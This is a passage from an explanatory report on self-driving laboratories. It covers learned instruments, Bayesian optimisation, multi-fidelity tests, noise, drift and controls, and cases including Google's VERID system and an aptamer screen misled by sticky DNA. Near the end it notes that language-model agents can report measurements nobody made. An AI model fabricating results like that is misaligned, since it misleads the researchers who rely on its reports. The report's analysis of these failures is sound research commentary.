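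Automated analysis does better on narrower tasks. Leeman and colleagues describe software that matches organic crystals to a library of calculated structures, and other software that sorts patterns by crystal symmetry. Neither refines the structure of an unknown compound. Szymanski and colleagues say A-Lab's software generally identifies the main compound in a powder reliably but may not identify mixtures conclusively. Attempts to make one molybdenum phosphate produced a glass, which has no sharp peaks for the software to match.

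People still have to check important claims, which limits the speed of the whole laboratory. A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World. If a careful manual refinement took one hour, checking every pattern would take nearly three full-time experts.

### Calibrating an instrument that learns

Laboratories calibrate a diffractometer by measuring a standard powder whose peaks have known positions. This shows that the angles are right, but not that the neural network will identify the right compound.

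Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, uses the term "learned measurement instruments" for systems whose conversion of raw data into a measured quantity is partly learned from training examples. Calibration traditionally assumes that this conversion stays fixed, so that a result on a standard also applies to the next sample. A test of a learned instrument may show only how well it works on data similar to the test data.

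A-Lab is an extreme case because its developers trained a separate network for each of its 57 targets, each with a different list of candidates, so it was in effect using 57 instruments. Even two laboratories with the same software could get different answers from the same pattern if their training data differed. Žliobaitė points out that this makes a failed replication hard to interpret.

A laboratory can still test whether the stated confidence is accurate by collecting 200 samples of known composition that the network had identified with 90 percent confidence and checking whether about 180 were right. But most of those samples would be well-known compounds, since nobody has a certified sample of a material that has never been made. The network could pass this test and still be badly overconfident about new materials, which are the ones A-Lab was built to find. Žliobaitė also warns that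 a single confidence score does not show whether the uncertainty comes from random noise, a poor model or a sample unlike the training data.

When a network interprets a diffraction pattern, anyone can use physics to calculate the pattern its guess should produce and compare that with the measured one. Leeman and colleagues found the unexplained peaks this way. Many other instruments that rely on machine learning lack this check. If a network estimates a cell's health from a photograph, no comparable equation works back from "healthy" to the image, so a laboratory has to test the cells in some other way.

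A laboratory could also test the software by hiding known but difficult samples among the unknown powders, including mixtures, disordered compounds, and compounds deliberately left off the network's list. The correct output for the omitted compounds would be "no match", so the laboratory could measure how often the software wrongly named a compound instead.

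## How does the loop decide what to measure next?

Once software has turned a reading into a number, such as a reaction yield of 70 percent, it has to choose the next experiment. Most self-driving laboratories do this with Bayesian optimisation, which weighs the predicted result of each untried experiment against the uncertainty of the prediction. The same approach can also choose between measurements, such as a quick, rough test and a slow, accurate one.

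### Predicting an untried experiment

Take a reaction whose yield depends on temperature. Before any experiment, a chemist expects a yield of about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The robot then runs the reaction at 80 degrees Celsius and measures 70 percent, using an instrument whose noise has a standard deviation of 5 points.

That result says a lot about the yield at 85 degrees and little about the yield at 100. A Gaussian process captures this with a kernel, a formula for how closely the results of two experiments should agree. A common kernel gives two experiments a distance d apart a correlation of:

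k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If ℓ is 10 degrees, the correlation is 0.88 for temperatures 5 degrees apart and 0.14 for those 20 degrees apart.

Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation the chemist started with, n the standard deviation of the noise, and y the measured yield. The prediction for an untried temperature is then:

mean = m + w(y − m)

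variance = s²(1 − wk), where w = ks² / (s² + n²)

At 85 degrees, this gives a yield of 66 percent with a standard deviation of 8. At 100 degrees, it gives 52 percent with a standard deviation of 15, almost the same as before the experiment. With more results, the software does the same calculation using matrices.

The uncertainties depend on the kernel as well as the data. With a length scale of 40 degrees and the same single measurement, the prediction for 100 degrees would also be 66 percent with a standard deviation of 8. Software usually estimates the length scale from the results, which is difficult when there are only a few.

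The reading at 80 degrees was noisy, so the model still predicts 68 percent there with a standard deviation of 5. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, point out that the software may therefore propose repeating an experiment. A repeat can help estimate the noise or confirm an apparent best result.

### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function, or scoring formula, is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, give the formula for a Gaussian process with predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ:

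EI = σ[ZΦ(Z) + φ(Z)], where Z = (μ − best) / σ

Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the bell curve at Z. With a best yield of 70 percent, two options might compare like this:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 72% | 68% |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| Z | 1 | −0.2 |
| Chance of beating 70% | 84% | 42% |
| Expected improvement | 2 × (0.841 + 0.242) = 2.2 | 10 × (−0.084 + 0.391) = 3.1 |

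The software tries option B, although its predicted yield is below the current best of 70 percent. B is only half as likely as A to beat 70 percent, but when it does, it gains about 7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for A. A bad result wastes only one experiment, because the laboratory still has its 70 percent recipe.

This choice depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If B's standard deviation were really 4, its expected improvement would be 0.8 and A would be the better choice. The two have equal expected improvement when B's standard deviation is about 7.7. If the model overestimates its uncertainty, the loop wastes experiments on unpromising recipes, and if the model underestimates it, the loop keeps testing small variations of a recipe it has already measured.

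### Choosing the test as well as the sample

Expected improvement assumes that every experiment costs the same and ends with the same measurement. Many laboratories can instead run a rough test first. After a rough reading, the software should move its estimate only part of the way towards that reading, so a rough test has a smaller expected improvement than an accurate one. Dividing by the cost then gives a simple way to compare them. For option B:

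| Test | Standard deviation of its noise | Cost | Expected improvement | Improvement per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Rough and cheap | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Very rough and cheap | 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Very rough, half price | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A very rough test can be worth running if it is cheap enough, but it is poor value at half the price of the accurate test.

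The table assumes that the rough test's errors are random. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns that a rough test can mislead the search if its bias varies between designs in ways the model does not account for. Ginkgo's small plates had this problem, since the recipe that was cheapest per gram in tubes had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists.

McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, let software choose both the molecule and the test on a real robotic platform at MIT. They were looking for molecules that block histone deacetylases, enzymes that help control which genes are active. The software chose from three tests over two rounds:

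| Test | Relative cost | Molecules chosen, round 1 | Molecules chosen, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, a computer prediction of how well the molecule fits the enzyme | 0.01 | 3,385 | 380 |
| Inhibition at a single concentration | 0.2 | 261 | 336 |
| Inhibition over a range of concentrations | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The laboratory started with a broad search that used few resources, then moved to more reliable tests. The best remaining candidate from the first round of docking blocked only 11 percent of the enzyme's activity in the second round, so the laboratory could not have relied on docking alone.

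Making the molecules limited the plan more than testing them did. The robots attempted 79 of the 261 molecules chosen in the first round and made 40. In the second round, they attempted 106 and made 70. For the most accurate test, chemists tried to make eight molecules by hand and succeeded with five. The search took a month and found several inhibitors that work at concentrations below one micromolar, though all were much weaker than the natural product trichostatin A.

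McDonald and colleagues did not run a competing search in the laboratory, so this result is not evidence that mixing tests saved money. Their evidence for that comes from replaying searches on existing data for five drug targets, with simulated single-concentration results. For one target, the mixed approach found top molecules about 30 percent faster than the next best method. For another, where the cheap and accurate tests agreed closely, screening every molecule with the cheap test and sending the best to the accurate one worked better. For a third, with a small set of similar molecules and little agreement between the tests, ordinary Bayesian optimisation with only the accurate test did best.

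### When is a cheap test worth including?

*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) suggests as a rule of thumb that the cheap test should cost less than about a tenth as much as the accurate one and have an R² above 0.8. R² measures how well the cheap result accounts for the accurate one, and a perfect score is 1.

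In three benchmarks from chemistry and materials science, adding a cheap, less accurate source cut the cost of the search by up to 56 to 68 percent, depending on the benchmark. When the cheap source's relative cost in one benchmark was raised from 0.17 to 0.5 and its R² lowered from 0.99 to 0.49, the saving disappeared with one acquisition function, and using both sources did worse than using the accurate source alone.

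The MIT platform would fail this rule badly, because its tests had a correlation of 0.38 (an R² of about 0.14). But docking cost only a hundredth as much as the most accurate test, and the model could learn which kinds of molecule docking predicted well. A single R² for the whole search averages over those differences. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but a very cheap test may be useful even if it fails.

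Torresi and Friederich's software instead keeps an inventory of partly processed samples. After each cheap measurement, it can continue with a promising sample or start a new one. In three of four tasks using existing chemical data, it found a molecule in the top 1 percent with half the budget that ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed. One task used a calculated property, which cost almost nothing, to help predict how well molecules dissolve in water.

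In the tests, treating every stage as equally expensive usually worked better than dividing the score by the cost. Dividing by cost favours short-term savings, so the software can keep running cheap tests when an accurate one would give it more information. All the tests used artificial functions or existing data, so the method still needs a trial on real equipment.

The agent that replayed the Toronto LC-MS campaign had to make a related choice about which samples to analyse within a fixed budget.

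### Accepting a prediction instead of measuring

The July 2026 design by Hur and Lee would sometimes skip the slow measurement. For a 3D-printed metal, the agent would accept a prediction of tensile strength from a quick hardness test, and order the slower tensile test only if the prediction was too uncertain.

The design applies the same idea to the proportions of different crystal structures in a metal. X-ray diffraction, the metal's composition and a calculated phase diagram would together replace some slow electron microscopy. Hur and Lee acknowledge that each of the three may be inadequate alone.

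The uncertainty has to be calibrated, so that a range described as 90 percent likely contains the true value about 90 percent of the time. Hur and Lee cite conformal prediction, a standard way to achieve this. In a simple version, the laboratory runs both tests on 99 samples and divides each prediction error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that sample. If the 90th smallest of these ratios is 2, the 90 percent range for a new sample is twice the model's uncertainty in each direction. A prediction with an uncertainty of 10 megapascals would then have a range of plus or minus 20, and a laboratory that can tolerate an error of 25 would accept it. If the uncertainty were 20, the range would be plus or minus 40, and the laboratory would send the sample for a tensile test.

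This guarantee holds only on average, and only for new samples that resemble the 99. An optimiser moves towards new recipes, so the calibration can become outdated as the search succeeds. Hidden pores, which the hardness test can miss, are a more difficult problem. If few of the 99 samples had such pores, the model could be confidently wrong about a porous one, and the agent would never order the test that would reveal this. Testing a random few of the samples with confident predictions would help catch such errors.

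Hur and Lee report no laboratory or simulation results. They are still building the laboratory and plan to compare the system's accuracy, cost and speed with those of measuring everything.

In *LABO*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do report results for a similar system, but its cheap source of data is a language model's guess instead of a measurement. They assume that the real result equals the guess multiplied by a constant, plus a discrepancy. The system runs a real experiment when the discrepancy accounts for more than 75 percent of the variance in its prediction. If the guess contributes a variance of 9 and the discrepancy contributes 16, the discrepancy's share is 64 percent, and the system relies on the language model. If further guesses reduce the guess's variance to 4, the discrepancy's share rises to 80 percent, and the system runs an experiment because more guesses would help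 little. This gate compares two sources of uncertainty, so unlike Hur and Lee's, it does not directly limit total uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues tested it on six tasks based on published data, and it found better results than four other methods for the same number of experiments. They also varied the threshold. In a search for porous materials that separate xenon from krypton, they got these averages over five runs:

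| Threshold | Guesses per experiment | Best separation score found |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 10.78 ± 0.28 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 11.23 ± 0.16 |
| 85% | 5.3 | 11.17 ± 0.12 |

Relying too little on the guesses clearly hurt the search. Chen and colleagues also conclude that relying on them too much can mislead it, but the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. Replacing the guesses with random numbers made the search slower and its final result worse, so the guesses contained useful information. Some of that information may have come from the published data itself, which the language model could have seen in training. The model would not have that advantage on a new laboratory problem.

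### The colour-mixing comparison

The dye experiment by Qin and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with a language-model agent on real equipment. Each method had one four-hour run of 48 wells for each target. The final error below is the best well's error, averaged over the three wavelengths, in units of optical density.

| Target | Wells to match: optimiser | Wells to match: agent | Final error: optimiser | Final error: agent |
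|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 | No match | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The optimiser finished closer to target 2, but both methods' final errors were within the plate reader's stated accuracy, so the difference means little. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would still have had a one-in-eight chance of matching all three targets first.

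The task also suits the agent's approach. In a dilute solution, each dye adds to the absorbance in proportion to its amount, so a few wells are almost enough to calculate a matching recipe. The agent used this by testing the pure liquids and applying simple equations. For target 3, its first straight-line model failed because the readings at 400 nanometres levelled off at high dye concentrations, so it switched to curves that flatten. The optimiser's Gaussian process assumed only that similar mixtures give similar readings. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same starting wells, repeat each search many times, and perhaps include an optimiser that uses the known physics of dyes.

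A task this simple can show that the equipment runs unattended and that an agent can learn from measurements. The agent did not know it was mixing colours, so it had to work from the numbers. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), by contrast, found that its agents did no worse when the results were shuffled. Classical methods consistently beat those agents at choosing genetic experiments and molecules. Qin and colleagues used a newer model that could run code, and either difference could explain the better result.

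A dye task cannot show how an agent would handle failed reactions, several competing goals or a response with many separate peaks. It also doesn't let the agent use knowledge of chemistry, which may be its main advantage elsewhere. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) describes tests on six sets of reactions in which every combination had already been measured. Language models did best when the options were categories, such as different reagents, and the choice required understanding chemistry. The paper recommends Bayesian optimisation for continuous quantities, such as the volumes in the dye task.

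The agent's extra cost was small, at $20.83 in model fees for its three searches.

### The acceleration factor

One way to compare two search methods is to count how many experiments each needs to reach the same result. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define the acceleration factor as:

AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the new method needs

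The dye agent's acceleration factor relative to the optimiser was 2.1 for target 1 and 1.5 for target 2. For target 3 it was more than 4, because the optimiser had not found a match after 48 wells.

Adesiji and colleagues collected 33 published acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They summarise this as reaching top results six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 cases used random sampling as the reference. Grouping their cases by reference gives very different medians:

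| Reference method | Cases | Median acceleration factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Evenly spread experiments, planned in advance | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Human experts | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The groups are small and cover different problems, so the table does not prove that the choice of reference caused the differences. But a plan fixed in advance is easy to beat, because it spends as many experiments on poor regions as on good ones. The comparison with human experts is the most relevant to a laboratory deciding whether to buy such a system, but it has the least evidence. In one of the two cases, the method compared with people was random search. In the other, Bayesian optimisation found the best temperature in 10 trials and people needed 13 or 14, but temperature was the only setting to adjust, so there was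 little room to do better.

Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger contest between Bayesian optimisation and 50 expert chemists, using existing data on a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken their average by the 15th. An acceleration factor calculated from this contest would depend heavily on the target yield.

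The choice of target also matters when the comparison is with random sampling. Random sampling needs about 69 experiments for an even chance of finding something in the top 1 percent, and about 693 for the top 0.1 percent. An optimiser that reaches the top 1 percent in 20 experiments and the top 0.1 percent in 40 therefore has acceleration factors of 3.4 and 17. Gongora and colleagues searched for tough 3D-printed structures and compared their optimiser with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor was 18 when the goal was to equal the grid's best design, and 56 when the comparison used the best design the optimiser found within a time limit.

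Most of the 33 figures come from replaying old experiments or from computer models. Only seven come from new experiments with both methods. None is below 1, perhaps partly because a group whose optimiser did worse than random choices would have little reason to report it.

The acceleration factor also measures savings in experiments, not time. A laboratory could test 96 random recipes on one plate in a single 20-hour incubation. An optimiser that needs only 16 experiments has an acceleration factor of 6, but would take 320 hours if it waited for each result before choosing the next recipe. Choosing recipes in batches would reduce the wait, but the optimiser would have fewer results to guide each choice.

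## How do noise, drift and missing control samples mislead the loop?

An optimiser that finds a good recipe in 16 experiments relies heavily on each reading, so one wrong reading can misdirect several later experiments. Noisy results mislead people too, but a closed loop compounds the error because it bases each round on the recipes that seemed best in the last, often before anyone has checked them.

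### The best of many readings

Suppose a robot tests 100 equally good recipes once each, with noise that has a standard deviation of 10 percent. About two-thirds of the readings will fall within 10 percent of the true value, but the highest will be about 25 percent above it on average. The software then appears to have found a recipe 25 percent better than the rest. Four replicates of each recipe would halve the noise, and with it the false gain. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and it grows with the number of recipes:

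| Equally good recipes | Apparent gain of the best, one reading each | Apparent gain of the best, four readings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 16% |

The effect can make a loop seem to be learning. Suppose the loop tests 100 variants of the latest winner in each of ten rounds, and all the variants are equally good. The best reading so far still rises from 25 percent above the true value after the first round to 32 percent after the tenth. Meanwhile, the search has narrowed to recipes similar to one that won by luck. An optimiser that calculates expected improvement from the highest raw reading also compares every new recipe with a yield that no recipe has.

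In the OpenAI and Ginkgo screen, each recipe had four replicates and the typical noise was 17 percent. If all 7,809 recipes had been equally good, noise alone would have made the highest-scoring one look about 30 percent better than average, so retesting the leading recipes was essential.

Recipes usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 percent and the noise has one of 10 percent, the best-scoring of 100 recipes appears 28 percent better than average but is only about 6 percent better. With four replicates of each recipe, the winner's apparent lead falls to 18 percent and its real lead rises to 9 percent.

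Running four replicates of each of 100 recipes also takes 400 wells instead of 100. Using those wells to test 400 different recipes once each would give a real gain of about 7 percent, so replicates are the better choice in this case. Testing more recipes is better if the real differences are 10 percent and the noise is 5 percent. Testing 400 recipes once each then gives a real gain of about 27 percent, compared with 24 percent for 100 recipes with four replicates.

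A laboratory can save measurements by testing every recipe once and repeating only the leaders. It should then judge each leader by its new readings alone. If a recipe wins with a first reading that is 25 percent too high, and three repeats average to the true value, the average of all four readings is still about 6 percent too high.

### When the fortieth run looks better than the first

Suppose the robot tests 40 temperatures in rising order, one per run. Temperature has no effect on the yield, but the detector drifts upwards by 0.5 percent of its starting value with each run. By the fortieth run, the reading is about 20 percent higher than in the first, and the software infers that heat raises the yield. Four consecutive replicates would not reveal the error, because they would all share almost the same drift.

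Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, list other causes, including ageing reagents, differences between reagent batches and changing room conditions. They warn that an agent can get worse over time if it assumes the same experiment will always give the same result.

The most direct way to detect drift is to measure the same standard repeatedly. If the robot measures it before the first temperature and after every ten, the five readings will be about 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The software can then divide each result by the nearest reading of the standard. Suppose recipe A reads 104 when the standard reads 105, and recipe B reads 112 when the standard reads 115. B's raw reading is 8 percent higher, but A's is 99 percent of the standard and B's is 97 percent.

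Dividing by the standard works if the drift multiplies every reading, as a brightening lamp does. If the drift adds the same amount to every reading, as stray light does, the software should subtract that amount instead. A blank sample can distinguish the two, because its reading stays near zero in the first case and rises in the second.

The standards are noisy too. If each reading has 2 percent noise, a straight line through the five readings gives a drift of 0.5 percent per run, with a standard error of 0.06. With 10 percent noise, the standard error is 0.3, and the laboratory could easily miss the drift. To detect it, the laboratory would need more standards or replicates of each.

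Testing in random order helps even when nobody suspects drift. If the robot shuffles the 40 temperatures, the drift no longer rises with temperature, so it acts like extra noise with a standard deviation of about 6 percent. Plotting the results against run number would then show the drift as an upward slope.

A closed loop cannot fully randomise the order of its experiments, because each choice depends on earlier results. The later runs test the recipes the optimiser ranks highest, so upward drift in the measurements looks like successful optimisation. Downward drift can hide a real improvement and send the software back to an early recipe. A loop that works in batches can shuffle the order within each batch, measure the same standards in every batch, and occasionally repeat a recipe from the first batch.

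### How good is the test?

Before searching for better recipes, a laboratory can check whether its test clearly separates a strong result from no result. Drug-screening laboratories often use the Z-prime factor, which they calculate from control samples:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive controls, which should give a strong signal, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the negative controls. If the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, Z′ is 1 − 27/90, or 0.7. Screeners usually want a value of at least 0.5. At zero, the ranges within three standard deviations of each mean just touch.

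A high Z′ shows that the test can tell strong results from failures, which is easier than ranking good recipes. If two recipes have true values of 95 and 100 and each reading has a standard deviation of 5, the worse recipe will read higher 24 percent of the time. A loop that starts by separating hits from failures and ends by comparing similar hits may therefore need more replicates as it goes on. Z′ also cannot show whether the test measures the right thing.

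In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) simulated how noise affects a search. They used a mathematical function of six variables in place of a laboratory and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 to each result. They ran the search ten times at each noise level. With more noise, the software found worse results for the same number of experiments, and its model became more uncertain.

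Volk and Abolhasani conclude that a high rate of experiments often cannot make up for poor precision. Even when the errors are independent, a laboratory with twice the noise needs four times as many readings to estimate a recipe's result equally well. Their simulation left out drift and bias, so it probably understates the damage that measurement error does in a real laboratory.

To measure precision, the robot should alternate the test recipe with random ones instead of repeating it back to back. Consecutive repeats may share the same temperature or residue in the tubing, so their results can agree more closely than they would during a real search.

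### VERID, Google's running model of a workbench

On 16 October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented a system for connecting agents to laboratory robots, along with a search for DNA that binds to proteins. The system, VERID (VERified Infrastructure for Discovery Laboratories), keeps a running model of everything on the workbench, including the position of each plate, the contents and liquid height of each well, and the number of unused pipette tips. An agent can query this model instead of inferring the state of the bench from photographs and logs.

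In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe how VERID checks the agent's program before the robot moves. VERID copies the model and runs the program on the copy, skipping through the waiting times. It rejects the program if, for example, a pipette would enter a plate with its lid on, draw from an empty well or hit the side of a container. When the agent sends the program to the robot, VERID checks it again against the current state of the bench.

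After the run, VERID saves the instrument readings, videos from above and from the side, and the state of the bench at each stage. A log links each line of the program to the robot's commands and the matching video frames. When a communication fault stopped one run on the fourth of four dyes, the agent resumed there without repeating the first three.

The check before a run is mostly bookkeeping, so it can confirm that a well has room for 100 microlitres but not that the liquid will mix properly. Delley and colleagues showed this with food dye and water. An agent had to halve the concentration of each of four dyes 11 times by moving liquid from one well to the next. For three of the dyes, the concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 at each step instead of 2.

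Such an error compounds, much as it would in a closed loop, because each step starts from the result of the last. Eleven twofold steps should dilute the dye 2,048 times, but at a factor of 1.5 per step they dilute it only 86 times, leaving the last well 24 times too concentrated.

The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watched the side video and found that the tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. Some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing from bottom to top brought the average factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. Even at 1.95, the last well would be about 30 percent too strong after 11 steps.

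### Seven wrong readings and one right one

In another test, the agent tried to lower eight tips into a trough of dye. VERID rejected the move because the tips spanned 72 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead and left the eighth dry. In the measurements afterwards, the eighth channel read 28 to 47 percent lower than the others, depending on the dye.

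The eighth channel read low because its tip had stayed dry, while mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with dye. That dye later washed into the wells and added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose. The agent found this by testing the obvious explanation, a faulty eighth channel. It ran the channels with all tips dry, then with the eighth left out of the mixing, and finally with the first left out. All eight channels agreed when the tips were dry, and in the other two runs the channel left out of the mixing read low.

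The outlier was therefore right, and the seven readings that agreed were about 40 percent too high. A program that discarded outliers would have thrown away the only correct value, and more replicates with the same procedure would have made the wrong value look more certain. Swapping the channels revealed the cause because it changed only the suspected source of the error.

More rounds can also make an estimate worse. In a third test, an agent had to work out the composition of four hidden dye mixtures using an overhead camera. Over four cycles, its error score rose from 247 to 307. It had added concentrated dye to some wells, which overloaded the camera's red channel, and relied on volumes too small for the robot to dispense accurately. The agent recorded both problems in notes for its successor, which scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. However, an agent with no notes had scored 85 on an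 earlier set. With only one run per set, the benefit of the notes is hard to separate from differences in difficulty between the sets.

### The false improvement in the myoglobin screen

In Google's protein work, a loop's reading improved while its performance at the task got worse. Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, asked AI agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen molecule. The targets included myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme that some known aptamers already bind.

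Each round took about ten days and tested roughly 1,000 designs. A supplier made the DNA, and researchers mixed it with magnetic beads coated in the target protein. They washed away the loose strands, then copied and sequenced those that remained. A design was enriched if it made up a larger share of the DNA after the wash than before, which suggested that it had bound to the protein.

A DNA strand that seemed to bind thrombin could have bound to the bead instead. The researchers therefore ran the same DNA over both bare beads and beads carrying thrombin, and from the second round they added HER2, a protein found on some breast cancers. They also included 53 random strands as negative controls, none of which counted as binders.

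| Measure for myoglobin | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All designs enriched at least twofold, before correction for bare beads | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New myoglobin designs that bound, after correction | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Specificity: share of binders that counted as on-target | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

Between the first two rounds, the raw reading almost doubled while the corrected success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. A loop given only the first row would have continued with the same kind of design.

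In a direct comparison in the second round, 9.3 percent of the agents' myoglobin designs bound myoglobin, compared with 13.9 percent of the designs intended for other targets. An agent that analysed the raw sequencing counts found the likely reason. Of the strands that bound indiscriminately, 97 percent were G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine. Their negative charge helps them stick to many surfaces.

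A Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), says that the system discovered the problem after controls were added. The paper's account is slightly different: bare beads were present in every round, but the agents enforced a correction for them only when planning the third. A control sample can keep the loop from being misled only if the software uses it before choosing the next experiment.

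### Why the reading rose

Enrichment was a proxy for recognising myoglobin, but it reflected both specific binding to myoglobin and general stickiness. An optimiser can raise it by increasing either, and will tend to increase whichever varies more among the designs, because that produces the highest scores.

The agent estimated that stickiness to beads explained 63.5 percent of the variation in enrichment in the second round. In a simple model where stickiness and the rest of the variation are independent and roughly bell-shaped, stickiness would account for the same share of a top design's lead. That lead would be repeatable, because a sticky strand sticks every time. Replicates correct for the selection effect but not for stickiness, which requires a control with the bead but no protein.

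A model trained on uncorrected readings learns the error too. Cutts and colleagues describe a classifier trained on readings from early rounds that had not yet been corrected for bare beads. It learned to favor runs of guanine, and its predictions on later pools were worse than chance.

The same error affected Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together and gives each pairing of protein and DNA a confidence score. None of its ten highest-scoring designs in the second round bound. The agent concluded that using the score to choose designs was "actively harmful", because the score favoured compact G-quadruplexes. To test this, the agents' pipeline put 25 designs with high Boltz-2 scores into the third round, and none bound.

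### What the agents changed

For the third round, the agents reduced the share of myoglobin designs with the simplest kind of G-quadruplex from 20.4 percent to 1.3 percent. They gave 72.3 percent of the designs other shapes, such as hairpins, in which a strand folds back and pairs with itself. They also stopped using Boltz-2 as a filter and relied on a simpler program that predicts whether a strand will fold cleanly.

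The third-round results support the diagnosis. About 45 percent of the new shapes bound myoglobin, compared with fewer than 3 percent of the remaining G-quadruplexes. Both groups went through the same test at the same time, so drift between rounds cannot explain the difference. A second operator repeated the screen, and the two operators agreed in 90 percent of cases on whether a design was enriched on myoglobin beads.

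The size of the improvement is less certain. With stricter thresholds, the success rate rose from 2.5 to 15.5 percent instead of from 3.7 to 33.5 percent. The specificity figure also depends on the mix of designs in the pool. In the second round it was 17 of 89 binders, with 17 designed for myoglobin and 72 for other targets. The pool held 183 myoglobin designs and 517 others, so even if both groups had bound at the same rate, the figure would have been only 26 percent.

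The correction for bare beads involves a judgement too. The myoglobin on a coated bead covers part of its surface, so Cutts and colleagues subtract only part of the bare-bead signal. On their logarithmic scale, where each unit is a doubling, the expected background in the third round was:

background = 0.43 × bare-bead enrichment − 0.45

To count as a binder, a design had to exceed this background by more than 1. A design that scored 3 on bare beads and 2 on myoglobin beads would have an expected background of 0.84, which its myoglobin score would exceed by 1.16. It could therefore count as a myoglobin binder even though it stuck better to bare beads. The researchers added a rule to prevent this for thrombin but describe none for myoglobin.

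The laboratory also had no working positive control for myoglobin. All four published thrombin aptamers showed up clearly on thrombin beads, but none of the four published myoglobin aptamers showed up clearly on myoglobin beads. The laboratory therefore could not calculate a meaningful Z-prime factor for myoglobin or tell how a true strong binder would score.

Testing the designs one at a time would help, but Cutts and colleagues did this only for thrombin. Four designs based on known aptamers bound well, with the best occupying half the available protein at about 25 nanomolar. Two designs with enrichment scores of 2.4 and 3.3 barely bound, even at the highest concentration tested. The best myoglobin design scored 3.6, so many of the new myoglobin binders could be weak, though scores may not be comparable between proteins. Google Research's post also mentions single-digit nanomolar binders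 for cancer targets, which goes beyond the individual test results in the paper.

### What people still did

Delley and colleagues tested VERID only on dye and water. In the aptamer screen, people mixed the DNA with the beads, prepared it for sequencing and matched the sequences to the designs. They gave the agents the counts without suggesting what had gone wrong. They also kept the test conditions fixed, although the agents proposed changing the salts, washing the beads more thoroughly and letting the DNA bind for longer. This made the rounds easier to compare, but the agents could improve only the designs and the analysis, not the measurement.

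According to 张, Google describes the work as a research prototype and says that scientists still have to review sequences, check plans and supervise the robots. In the aptamer screen, however, Cutts and colleagues ordered the DNA as the agents had specified it, without vetting individual sequences, although the supplier's software screened the order for biological hazards. In supervised VERID runs, an operator had to approve each program, and the approval applied only to the exact version that had passed the simulation. The test with hidden dye mixtures ran without supervision.

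## What mistakes do AI agents make with physical results?

A faulty reading can mislead any program that chooses experiments. An agent built on a language model can also make mistakes when it interprets images, proposes explanations, writes reports or decides what to do next. For example, it can report a measurement that nobody made, which a statistical optimiser will never do. Researchers have seen most of these mistakes on real instruments, but few have counted how often they happen.

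### Misreading a signal

A scanning tunnelling microscope images individual atoms by moving a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measuring the current between them. The image depends on the last few atoms of the tip, which nobody can see directly. An operator therefore reshapes the tip with voltage pulses or by touching it lightly to the surface, then takes another image and judges whether it has improved. The process can take hours. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, after a person taught them the procedure.

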